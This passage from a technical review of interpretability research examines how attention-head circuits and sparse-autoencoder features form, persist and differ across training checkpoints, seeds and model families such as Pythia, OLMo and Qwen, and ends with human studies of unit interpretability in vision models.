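Some parts of the circuits also differed across models. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate-token heads, but the larger models did. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, while in Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the wrong name.

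Heads can change roles during training, which limits how early a researcher can usefully analyse a model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) argues that finding a circuit doesn't require the final model. In OLMo 1B, two of the three heads in the final induction circuit were identifiable after 10 billion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of training. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same developers, a similar share of the final circuit's heads was identifiable after 41 billion tokens, or 0.8 per cent. Such early checkpoints may be enough for induction, but Pythia-160M's layer-4 head had not yet become a name mover at 1 per cent of training, or 3 billion tokens, and at 10 per cent it was about to stop being one.

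### Overlap and circuit size

Tigges and colleagues also compared the circuits as sets of heads and perceptrons, using the Jaccard similarity

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. They compared each checkpoint's circuit with the earlier ones and smoothed the results over time. Circuits in larger models tended to overlap more from one checkpoint to another, while those in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models changed more abruptly. The gendered-pronoun circuit could change substantially even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit fluctuated but rose over time. It rose more smoothly when the researchers compared edges weighted by importance, so some of the fluctuation probably came from components near the cut-off.

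Jaccard similarity needs a baseline because it depends on how much of the model the circuits contain. Two random circuits that each include half of a model's components would overlap by about 0.33, whereas two that each include a tenth would overlap by about 0.05. For further comparison, Li and Subramani measured overlap in five finished models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Two attribution methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found for different tasks with one of these methods overlapped by 0.56. So the choice of method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does.

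High overlap can also come from components that are necessary for every task. Li and Subramani, using the same method as Tigges and colleagues, found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits shared many perceptron blocks, which are large units that probably do many jobs. Overlap between two checkpoints' circuits could therefore stay high even if the part specific to the indirect-object task had changed.

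Low overlap is equally ambiguous. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models and concludes that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. Circuits found on one sample of prompts did just as well on another (in Pythia-160M, accuracy was 0.922 on the original sample and 0.921 on the new one). The edges these circuits shared did much worse alone, with an accuracy of 0.618 in Pythia-160M and 0.124 in Pythia-1.4B, where the full circuits reached 0.879. With only the shared edges, the probability of the right answer still rose through the layers in nearly the same pattern as with the full circuits. This is fairly weak evidence that the computation is the same, because different algorithms could also assemble the answer at the same depth.

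Larger models had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so only the greater-than correlation is significant. Tigges and colleagues think that larger models spread each job over more heads instead of making individual heads more specialised. Larger models also have more heads, 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B compared with 48 in Pythia-70M, so a circuit can gain components while becoming a smaller share of the model.

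### When and where previous-token heads appear

The analysis by Tigges and colleagues covers several sizes but only one training run of each, so it can't show how much the timing varies between runs. Trott used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and scored every head directly, which avoids the problem with early circuits. For a passage of $n$ tokens, the score is

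$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,i-1),$$

where $A_h(i,i-1)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to the preceding token when processing token $i$. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 1. The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

Trott measured the scores at 16 checkpoints, most of them in the first thousand training steps, and took the highest-scoring head in each model. Strong attention to the preceding token appeared around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single smooth curve based only on the logarithm of the training step explained 95 per cent of the variance across all sizes and seeds. On average, trajectories correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

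The location of these heads varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, there was some evidence of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to the preceding token on average.

The $R^2$ is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because a single curve will fit all the models well if they stay low and then jump within the same short period. The checkpoints near the jump are about a factor of two apart, too far to reveal small differences in timing. Because Trott used each model's highest-scoring head, the curve would stay flat if one head lost the function while another gained it. The consistent timing is therefore compatible with the changes of role that Tigges and colleagues found. Trott measured where the heads attend, but not how removing them affects the model's predictions.

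Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, looked at position with many more training runs. They trained 50 copies of each small GPT-style model, with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each GPT-2-small configuration, changing only the seed between copies. For each head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged the similarity over copies. In an eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 and recovered in the last layers. When they allowed matches from any layer, most heads still matched one at a similar depth, although middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

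Part of the dip may come from how heads are matched. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the first and last layers resemble one another more than those in the middle do, which makes a close match easier to find. Attention sinks could also raise the scores, because two heads that attend mostly to the first token have similar patterns whatever else they do. But weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, made heads considerably more stable across seeds, so two developers using the same architecture and data could get less similar heads if they trained their models differently.

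### Numerical comparison in three model families

All Pythia models share a training recipe, so they can't show what happens when the recipe changes. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and all were at least 98 per cent accurate. The corrupted prompts swapped the two numbers.

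In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers patched each head's output at the final token from the clean prompt into the corrupted one. Two heads in layer 24 restored 37 and 20 per cent of the difference between the two prompts' answers, while no other head restored more than about 7 per cent. When the researchers plotted the activations along their two directions of greatest variation, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before layer 24 and clearly separated after it. Adding the main direction of either layer 24 head's output shifted the answer and could reverse it. Both heads received input from a head in layer 20. One contributed most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No".

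The other Qwen models looked similar, with one or two important heads in a middle or late layer and a clear separation only after that layer. In Llama, the separation appeared by layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15, and in Gemma it appeared from about layer 18, before the strongest head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly amplify an existing signal and that the computation is spread over many components. All six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number.

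The patching results only partly support this division between families. The table gives the share of the answer difference that each model's three strongest heads restored:

| Model | Strongest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
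| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Gemma clearly lacks a dominant head. But Llama's strongest head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's, so the main evidence that Llama differs is the earlier separation. The plots of that separation show only two directions, so the answer could already be present before layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B in a direction with less variation. A linear probe trained on each layer would test this better.

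Model family is also confounded with size and training, because Llama and Gemma are the two largest models and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned. Bhardia and colleagues stopped tracing connections in these two because they couldn't find a clear set of heads to start from. They acknowledge that both models may still have a circuit in a form their tools don't reveal. The study is therefore stronger evidence that Qwen models resemble one another than that Llama and Gemma use a different algorithm.

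### The indirect-object task outside Pythia

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, made a closer comparison with the Pythia results by running the indirect-object task on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The two OLMo models share training data, while Pythia differs from both in data and architecture. Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

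| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. To check that the effects weren't just general damage, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers ten times. This lowered accuracy by an average of 4 points for S-inhibition in Pythia, 7 points for S-inhibition in OLMo, and less than 1 point for name movers in OLMoE. The result for OLMo's name movers is less clear, because removing random heads there lowered accuracy by about 10 points, give or take 9.

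The Pythia column appears to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer, but the two studies define name movers differently and measure different effects. Tigges and colleagues required a head to copy names and isolated its direct contribution. Xu required only that a head attend to the right name, and measured the effect of removing it while the rest of the model could compensate. When Xu removed Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6 per cent and the model began to favour the wrong name, which fits the last two steps of the circuit that Tigges and colleagues described. The 82-point drop is harder to interpret because previous-token heads are useful for many things, so removing them may harm the model's processing in general. Xu also notes that the random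 control is unreliable for heads in the earliest layers.

Accuracy also makes OLMoE look more different than it is. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 per cent of prompts, but on about 41 per cent it ranked some other word above both names. Removing its S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads are therefore important in OLMoE too, by the score that Tigges and colleagues used.

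Xu's prompts may also be unusual. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57 per cent of them, well below its accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

On the three other tasks, Xu again found different effects across models. Removing the heads chosen for the greater-than task lowered Pythia's performance by 69 points, OLMoE's by 5 and OLMo's by 1. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on all three tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models may generally rely on such heads, but OLMoE is the only one Xu tested.

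Two other comparisons found both similarities and differences between models' circuits. *Beyond Patching* (2026) groups tasks by the similarity of their circuits and reports nearly the same groups in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In Pythia, though, the heads shared across tasks were concentrated in layers 9 and 10, and ablating them had no significant effect on any task. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares a Qwen and a DeepSeek code model on two programming languages. Both had circuits for the same concepts, but these were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek.

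Agreement among Pythia models is therefore weak evidence about other families. The models share a tokenizer, data and training set-up, and any of these could cause the common timing or favour one solution. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to Pythia and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. A researcher could reasonably use Pythia's circuit as a first hypothesis about OLMo or Llama, but would still have to test each step in those models.

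The studies of several families, by contrast, test only one training run of each model. If a second Pythia run relied on S-inhibition heads instead of previous-token heads, the differences Xu found between families might be no larger than those between seeds. Researchers could start checking this with the existing seeds of Pythia-410M, a model that learned the task about as quickly as any larger model Tigges and colleagues tested.

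## Following features through training

Tigges and colleagues could observe head 6 of layer 4 in Pythia-160M stop acting as a name mover because an attention head keeps the same position in the network throughout training. Features are harder to follow because the direction that represents a feature can change. The direction for plural nouns at step 1,000 may mean nothing at step 143,000, when a different direction represents them. To find out when features appear and disappear, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same feature at different checkpoints.

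Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a useful vocabulary for this. They study why networks forget an old task while learning a new one. For them, a feature is a pattern in the input, such as the colour yellow, and the feature vector $\phi_i$ is the direction and strength with which a layer encodes it. Further training can rotate the vector or change its length. Either change can make the feature harder to read, which they measure by its allocated capacity:

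$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i^\top\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i^\top\phi_j)^2}.$$

Suppose the layer has only two feature vectors, both of length one and 60 degrees apart, and one of them represents "yellow". The capacity of "yellow" is $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. If its vector shrinks to half that length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Later layers can't recover lost capacity. They can also lose a feature that still has full capacity if its vector rotates and the weights that read it don't change to match, but realigning those weights restores the feature.

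A feature can therefore keep its meaning while its direction changes, so direction is a poor way to identify a feature across training. The set of inputs that activate the feature is a better way, but this set can change too. Suppose a feature fires on "men" and "women" early in training and on all plural nouns for people at the end. We could call this one feature that became broader, or two features. The network's weights don't determine which description is correct, and the choice depends on the convention each tracking method uses.

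### Three ways to track a feature

In a crosscoder trained on several checkpoints, a feature's direction can rotate or shrink from one checkpoint to the next. But the feature's activation on each token is shared across checkpoints, so the crosscoder represents it as one feature only while it fires on the same tokens. If the tokens change, the crosscoder needs a second feature, and the first seems to disappear while a new one appears.

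*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović et al., 2026) instead trains a separate SAE at each checkpoint and matches the features afterwards. The tokens a feature fires on can then change gradually, but small changes can add up. Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens at each of four checkpoints and shares 60 of them with its match at the next one. The correlation between successive versions is about 0.6, yet the first and third may share only 20 tokens, and the first and fourth none. Separate training also makes a feature seem to vanish when the second SAE fails to learn it, which often happens even when SAEs are retrained on the same activations.

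In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), Yang Xu and colleagues initialize each SAE with the weights of another checkpoint's SAE, so that features keep their numbers. The likely error is false persistence, where a feature can appear to survive because the SAE's training hardly changed it. Korznikov and colleagues found that leaving features nearly unchanged need not lower an SAE's scores much.

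### Crosscoders for Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used shared dictionaries to study how models learn subject-verb agreement. They compared Pythia and OLMo with BLOOM, a multilingual model, all with about 1 billion parameters. To choose checkpoints, they looked for jumps in accuracy on agreement tests or sharp changes in the middle layer's activations. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, at 128 million training tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

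Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and an L1 penalty, and covered the middle layer at two or three checkpoints. Its training data was 400 million tokens, drawn from the model's own training text or, for BLOOM, from a similar mix of languages. To test reconstruction, Bayazit and colleagues replaced the middle layer's output with the crosscoder's version and measured the rise in prediction error, in nats (the unit of error when it is computed with natural logarithms):

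| Model | Checkpoints in the three-way crosscoder (training tokens) | Rise in prediction error at each |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| OLMo | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| BLOOM | 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |

The crosscoders didn't break down on early checkpoints, though the behavior of SAEs on random networks made that a reasonable worry. The small rises in loss at those checkpoints don't mean that early activations are easier to reconstruct, because, as Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge, a model that predicts badly has little performance to lose. In a crosscoder for Pythia at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the rise at the earlier checkpoint was 0.00.

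The rise of 0.54 for the finished Pythia model is more concerning. The crosscoder misses much of what that model uses, and training with a joint loss tends to drop features that only one checkpoint has. The dictionary may therefore lack features that appear late.

### Relative Indirect Effect

To see when a feature matters for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues measured how removing it changes the model's answer. For the prompt "The octopi", the right continuation is "have" and the wrong one is "has". Their score is

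$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{right}),$$

and the indirect effect $\mathrm{IE}_j^c$ of feature $j$ at checkpoint $c$ is the rise in $m$ when they set the feature's strength to zero, so it is positive if the feature helps the model answer correctly. They estimated it for all features at once with integrated gradients, using ten points between zero and the actual strengths. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is then each checkpoint's share of the total:

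$$\mathrm{RelIE}_j^c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_j^c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_j^{c'}|}.$$

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 would have the same shares, but Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero. If they did this before the shares were calculated, effects of 0.09, 0.27 and 0.09 would give shares of 0, 1 and 0, and the feature would seem to exist at only one checkpoint. But some published shares are as low as 0.01, which would require a total effect of at least 6 or 7 if the cut-off came first, so they may have used the cut-off only to select features.

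The absolute values also hide changes of sign. A feature with effects of 0.3, −0.9 and 0.3 gets the same shares as the first example, although it hurt the model at the middle checkpoint. A feature that goes from helping to doing equal harm would look stable. It is safer to read the signed effects, which Bayazit and colleagues plot separately for the strongest features.

A third problem is that effects can grow simply because the model becomes more confident. If all effects double between two checkpoints, every feature has a share of 0.33 at the first and 0.67 at the second, even though none has become more important relative to the others. Dividing each effect by the sum of all features' effects at that checkpoint would correct for this.

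The relative decoder norm depends only on the length of a feature's vector, whereas RelIE also depends on whether later layers use the feature. Masip and colleagues draw this distinction between encoding and readout. To compare the two measures, Bayazit and colleagues ablated the ten most important features for each of four agreement tasks, one at a time, and compared the damage at pairs of checkpoints. The ratio of the damages had an average rank correlation with RelIE of 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo. For the relative decoder norm, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.84.

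The norm did slightly better for OLMo between 4 and 33 billion tokens (0.94 against 0.92). RelIE also has a built-in advantage, because it estimates the same effects that the ablations measure. The test therefore supports the gradient approximation, but it can't show that a crosscoder feature represents the same thing at both checkpoints.

### From word endings to grammar

Bayazit and colleagues described the ten most important features at each checkpoint from the texts that activated them most, without seeing the RelIE values. These are some of the features from the three-way crosscoder for Pythia:

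| Feature fires on | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, as in "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

They conclude that models first rely on detectors for particular tokens and later develop more abstract grammatical features. Their examples fit this trend, but the full lists of features are more mixed. Two of the nine features specific to the final Pythia checkpoint detect line breaks, and three detect names. When they compared only the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, one feature specific to the earlier checkpoint fired on plural nouns for groups of people, while those specific to the later one included a comma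 detector. In OLMo, a detector for nouns formed from verbs was specific to the earliest checkpoint, and three of the seven features specific to the last one detected line breaks. Counting the abstract and token-level features at each checkpoint, with a grader who doesn't know the hypothesis, would test the trend better than selected examples.

The "man" feature seems to disappear at 4 billion tokens and then return. The model may have stopped using it for a while, or the crosscoder may have represented "man" with other features at that point, as L1 crosscoders sometimes do when comparing a base model with its chat version. Latent scaling, which Minder and colleagues developed to check for that problem, could also distinguish between these explanations here.

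Bayazit and colleagues compared pairs of languages in BLOOM by counting how many of the ten most important features for number agreement they shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion training tokens, fell slightly for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 55 billion, and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared less, and most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages responded to punctuation or brackets.

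The descriptions only partly support the idea that single-language features merge into multilingual ones. After 6 billion tokens of training, BLOOM had a main-verb detector that worked only in English, but also a plural-noun detector that worked in six languages. Five of the six features specific to the last checkpoint had no clear interpretation.

### About 50 persistent features

Stecher and colleagues followed features through Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They trained a top-k SAE at each checkpoint for each of four layers. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active per token. They counted a feature as alive if it fired on at least 0.5 per cent of 20,000 test tokens. They matched features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints so as to maximise the total correlation between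 firing patterns, and accepted a match if its correlation was at least 0.5.

A feature counted as persistent if it lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger had 49, and Stecher and colleagues call them the model's carrier scaffold. By step 1,000, 73 per cent of these features were already present in the smaller model and 59 per cent in the larger. The smaller model's prediction error was still above 5 nats at that step, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

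The definition favours early features, because one that lasts through four checkpoints must have appeared by step 40,000. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter definitions strengthen the result, with all 37 features that last through six checkpoints present at step 1,000, but a feature can't last through all six unless it is present by then. The 73 per cent is more informative, because those features could have first appeared at step 10,000 or 40,000.

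To measure how much the persistent features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from all four layers at once. They compared the rise in prediction error with the rise from removing similar numbers of other features. One comparison group was broad features that didn't persist, where broad means that a feature's firing covers that of at least ten others. The other was narrow features. The table gives the rise in nats, with 95 per cent intervals:

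| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

The intervals for persistent and non-persistent features overlap in the smaller model. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 would have an interval of about −0.16 to 0.82, so persistence may make no difference there. But both estimates use the same 32 blocks of text, so an interval computed from the block-by-block differences could be narrower. In the larger model the difference is clear. All the intervals reflect only variation between texts, not between training runs or sets of SAEs.

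Stecher and colleagues also report that persistent features matter about 91 times as much as narrow ones in the smaller model. That ratio has little meaning because its denominator, the effect of the narrow features, is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model the ratio is about 2, and removing narrow features does more damage than removing the broad ones that didn't persist.

The effect in the smaller model also comes from an unexpected subset, the 19 persistent features that were hardest to interpret. Many of these respond to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Removing them raised the error by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55), while removing the other 32, which include features for discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). This seems to support the objection that the scaffold is only a product of tokenisation, since there is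 no measurable effect when the token-level features are left out of the removal. Stecher and colleagues argue instead that the result answers that objection.

### Whether retraining noise could pass for births and deaths

Stecher and colleagues report that features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. Part of this figure comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval is 1,000 steps long, while the other five cover 142,000 steps. If retraining the SAEs produced the same number of false births in every interval, the rate per step would still be 28 times higher in the first interval than across the other five.

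Noise can't be the whole explanation. Stecher and colleagues weight each birth by the number of test tokens on which the new feature fires. For Pythia-160M, the weighted totals are 1.29 million in the first interval, 154,000 in the second, and 91,000 in the last four combined, whereas noise alone should produce similar totals in every interval. One would also expect a large early reorganisation when a random network starts to learn.

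The results on which features survive are easier to explain by noise. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the features alive at step 1,000 with the most varied firing patterns survived to the end, compared with 0.6 per cent of those with the least varied. Survival requires five successful matches in a row. If each match succeeds independently with the same probability, that probability is 0.84 for a survival rate of 43 per cent and 0.36 for a rate of 0.6 per cent. Both are plausible for SAEs retrained on an unchanged model, because retraining tends to recover frequent features but not rare ones.

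These SAEs may also be unusually unstable, because they had very little training data. The stated settings give 256,000 activations per SAE, and another passage gives 128,000. Each SAE for the smaller model has about 49,000 features, so the average feature would have been active fewer than 200 times during training. Bayazit and colleagues used 400 million tokens to train a dictionary a third of that size.

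Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with new random seeds, and the number of persistent features changed by at most 12 per cent. They also used an SAE trained on more data. But a stable count doesn't show that each run finds the same features. A more direct test would be to train several SAEs on one unchanged checkpoint, match their features as if the SAEs came from different checkpoints, and count how many features appear or disappear. Only turnover above that level would be evidence of change in the model.

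The last layer of Pythia-160M is an extreme example of misleading feature deaths. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active SAE features there fell from 612 to 39. The model's predictions kept improving over the same period, and there is no reason to think it lost hundreds of concepts. The layer's activations had become concentrated in far fewer directions, and the SAE could no longer represent them. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training an SAE on ten times as much data gave 38 active features instead of 37, so too little training wasn't the cause.

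Noise may also contribute to the finding that persistent features matter more. Features that fire often are easier for a new SAE to recover, and removing them is likely to do more damage. Stecher and colleagues matched the non-persistent features by layer and by how many other features they cover, but don't mention matching them by firing rate. They did use firing at step 1,000 to predict which features would persist. Their predictor ranked a future persistent feature above another feature about 80 per cent of the time, mostly because broad features tended to persist, but only 4 of its 37 top candidates in the smaller model were persistent.

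Stecher and colleagues also claim that a feature's function settles before its direction. At step 1,000, the firing patterns of persistent features correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to the final directions. Using the step 1,000 directions in the final SAEs raised the error by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than removing the features did.

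A rotation of the whole activation space, like the one McCann fitted between two checkpoints of a Pythia-70M run, would produce the same result, because it changes features' directions but not their firing patterns. Stecher and colleagues could test for this by fitting one rotation between the checkpoints and comparing the directions again. The same check would help evaluate their untested prediction that fine-tuning rotates the directions of persistent features without changing what the features respond to.

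### One dictionary for the output weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, avoid part of the identity problem by studying weights instead of activations. A language model's output matrix has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and the row for "keys" belongs to "keys" at every checkpoint. They fitted one sparse dictionary to the rows of all tokens at 32 checkpoints, for three sizes of Pythia and for OLMo-2-7B. The dictionary works like a crosscoder, with a strength $z_{v,j}$ for token $v$ and feature $j$, and a direction $d_j^{(t)}$ at checkpoint $t$. The feature is active at a checkpoint only if

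$$z_{v,j}\,\lVert d_j^{(t)}\rVert_2 > \theta_j,$$

where $\theta_j$ is a learned threshold. With a strength of 2, a threshold of 0.8 and directions of length 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the feature is inactive at the first checkpoint and active at the other two. A feature can therefore emerge or fade without changing its number. He and colleagues took this rule from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2026), in which Ge, Shu and colleagues trained checkpoint crosscoders on activations from 800 million tokens of text.

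On Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found that a dictionary shared across 32 checkpoints had an explained variance within 0.1 of that of separate SAEs at every checkpoint. The shared dictionary also used 1.9 to 3.5 per cent of its features at a time, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the separate SAEs. This is a good result for the shared design, at least for output weights, but it concerns reconstruction and doesn't show that the features' histories are correct.

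Those histories depend partly on which checkpoints go into the dictionary. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of the features peaked early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02 per cent when He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256. The mix of early, persistent and late features also varied with the dictionary's size and sparsity. The share of features that decay early therefore reflects the particular dictionary as much as the model.

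The timing of the overall change was more stable. He and colleagues combined six measures of change, such as how far the directions rotate, and looked for the period when they coincided. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for Pythia models, this period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of training. The peak was distinguishable from a null baseline that shifted each measure in time ($p$ = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). OLMo-2-7B also had an early peak, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from the baseline ($p$ = 0.12).

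This timing affects how to interpret the crosscoder results on agreement. Pythia reached 1 billion tokens at about step 500 and 4 billion at about step 1,900, so its output weights reorganised between two of the checkpoints that Bayazit and colleagues compared. RelIE measures a feature's effect on the model's output, which can grow because the output weights have learned to use information that was already present. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state identified almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. He and colleagues found the same early gap in Pythia-1B. Some grammatical features may therefore exist earlier than their RelIE values suggest. Measuring each feature's effect on a probe for subject number, as well as on the next word, would help distinguish the emergence of a feature from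 a change in how the output weights use it.

He and colleagues also tested whether the output weights can change this timing by training 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast those weights learned. The typical feature of the output weights peaked at step 128 at a quarter of the normal learning rate, at step 64 at the normal rate and at step 32 at four times the normal rate. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed also closed later in the model whose output weights learned slowest, by step 2,048 instead of step 1,024. The final prediction errors of all the models were still within 0.06 nats of one another. He and colleagues trained each model only once. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, because output weights make up about 42 per cent of the parameters at this size, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B.

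## Comparing vision models with each other and with language models

Researchers could match features between Pythia and Mamba because both models process the same tokens. Vision transformers process image patches instead, and many have a class token, an extra position that summarizes the whole image. An SAE trained on patches can show where in an image a feature fires, while one trained on the class token shows only which images it fires on.

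Researchers evaluate SAEs on image encoders such as Meta's DINOv2 by measuring how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction explains, or by training a classifier on the SAE's features and checking its accuracy. They can't measure the rise in next-token prediction error because these encoders don't predict a next token. Most use ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

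To find out what a feature responds to, people look at the images that activate it most, or at feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate it strongly. A person, or a model that handles images and text, then judges the resulting explanation.

### Asking people to predict what a unit responds to

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people understand units better in larger vision models. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then had to choose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

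The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, an old convolutional network with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They also differed in architecture, resistance to adversarial images, and training data, which went from about a million ImageNet photographs to 400 million captioned images. Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit.

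When the reference images were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models weren't statistically significant. People did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs, even though researchers had spent years refining them for GoogLeNet.

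The 80 per cent comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the strongest and weakest activators in ImageNet. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. In a set of a million images, about 10,000 activate a unit more than one at the 99th percentile does, although the researchers describe this version as only slightly harder. Nine examples from the very top may not show how a unit behaves at lower activations. The researchers found no separate peaks in the activations, which would have suggested different kinds of behaviour, but a unit can respond to several unrelated things without producing such peaks.

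The study also lacks a baseline from untrained networks. Zimmermann and colleagues expected a score of 0.5 for a random black box, but a unit with random weights might respond to green or bright images, and people could learn this pattern from 18 examples.

The 2023 result concerns single units, which are poor features if models use superposition. A larger model could have clearer features without having clearer units, so later researchers turned to learned features. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to analyse about 6,600 features across all layers of vision transformers. The features progressed from simple patterns to meaningful concepts, and some specialised in curves or positions in the image. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and scored how consistently each dimension recurred. The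 widely shared dimensions were interpretable and predicted both human similarity judgements and neural activity in macaque visual cortex. These studies show that vision models contain recognisable features, but they don't overturn the 2023 result, which concerned whether scale makes units easier for people to predict.

### SAEs on image encoders and image generators

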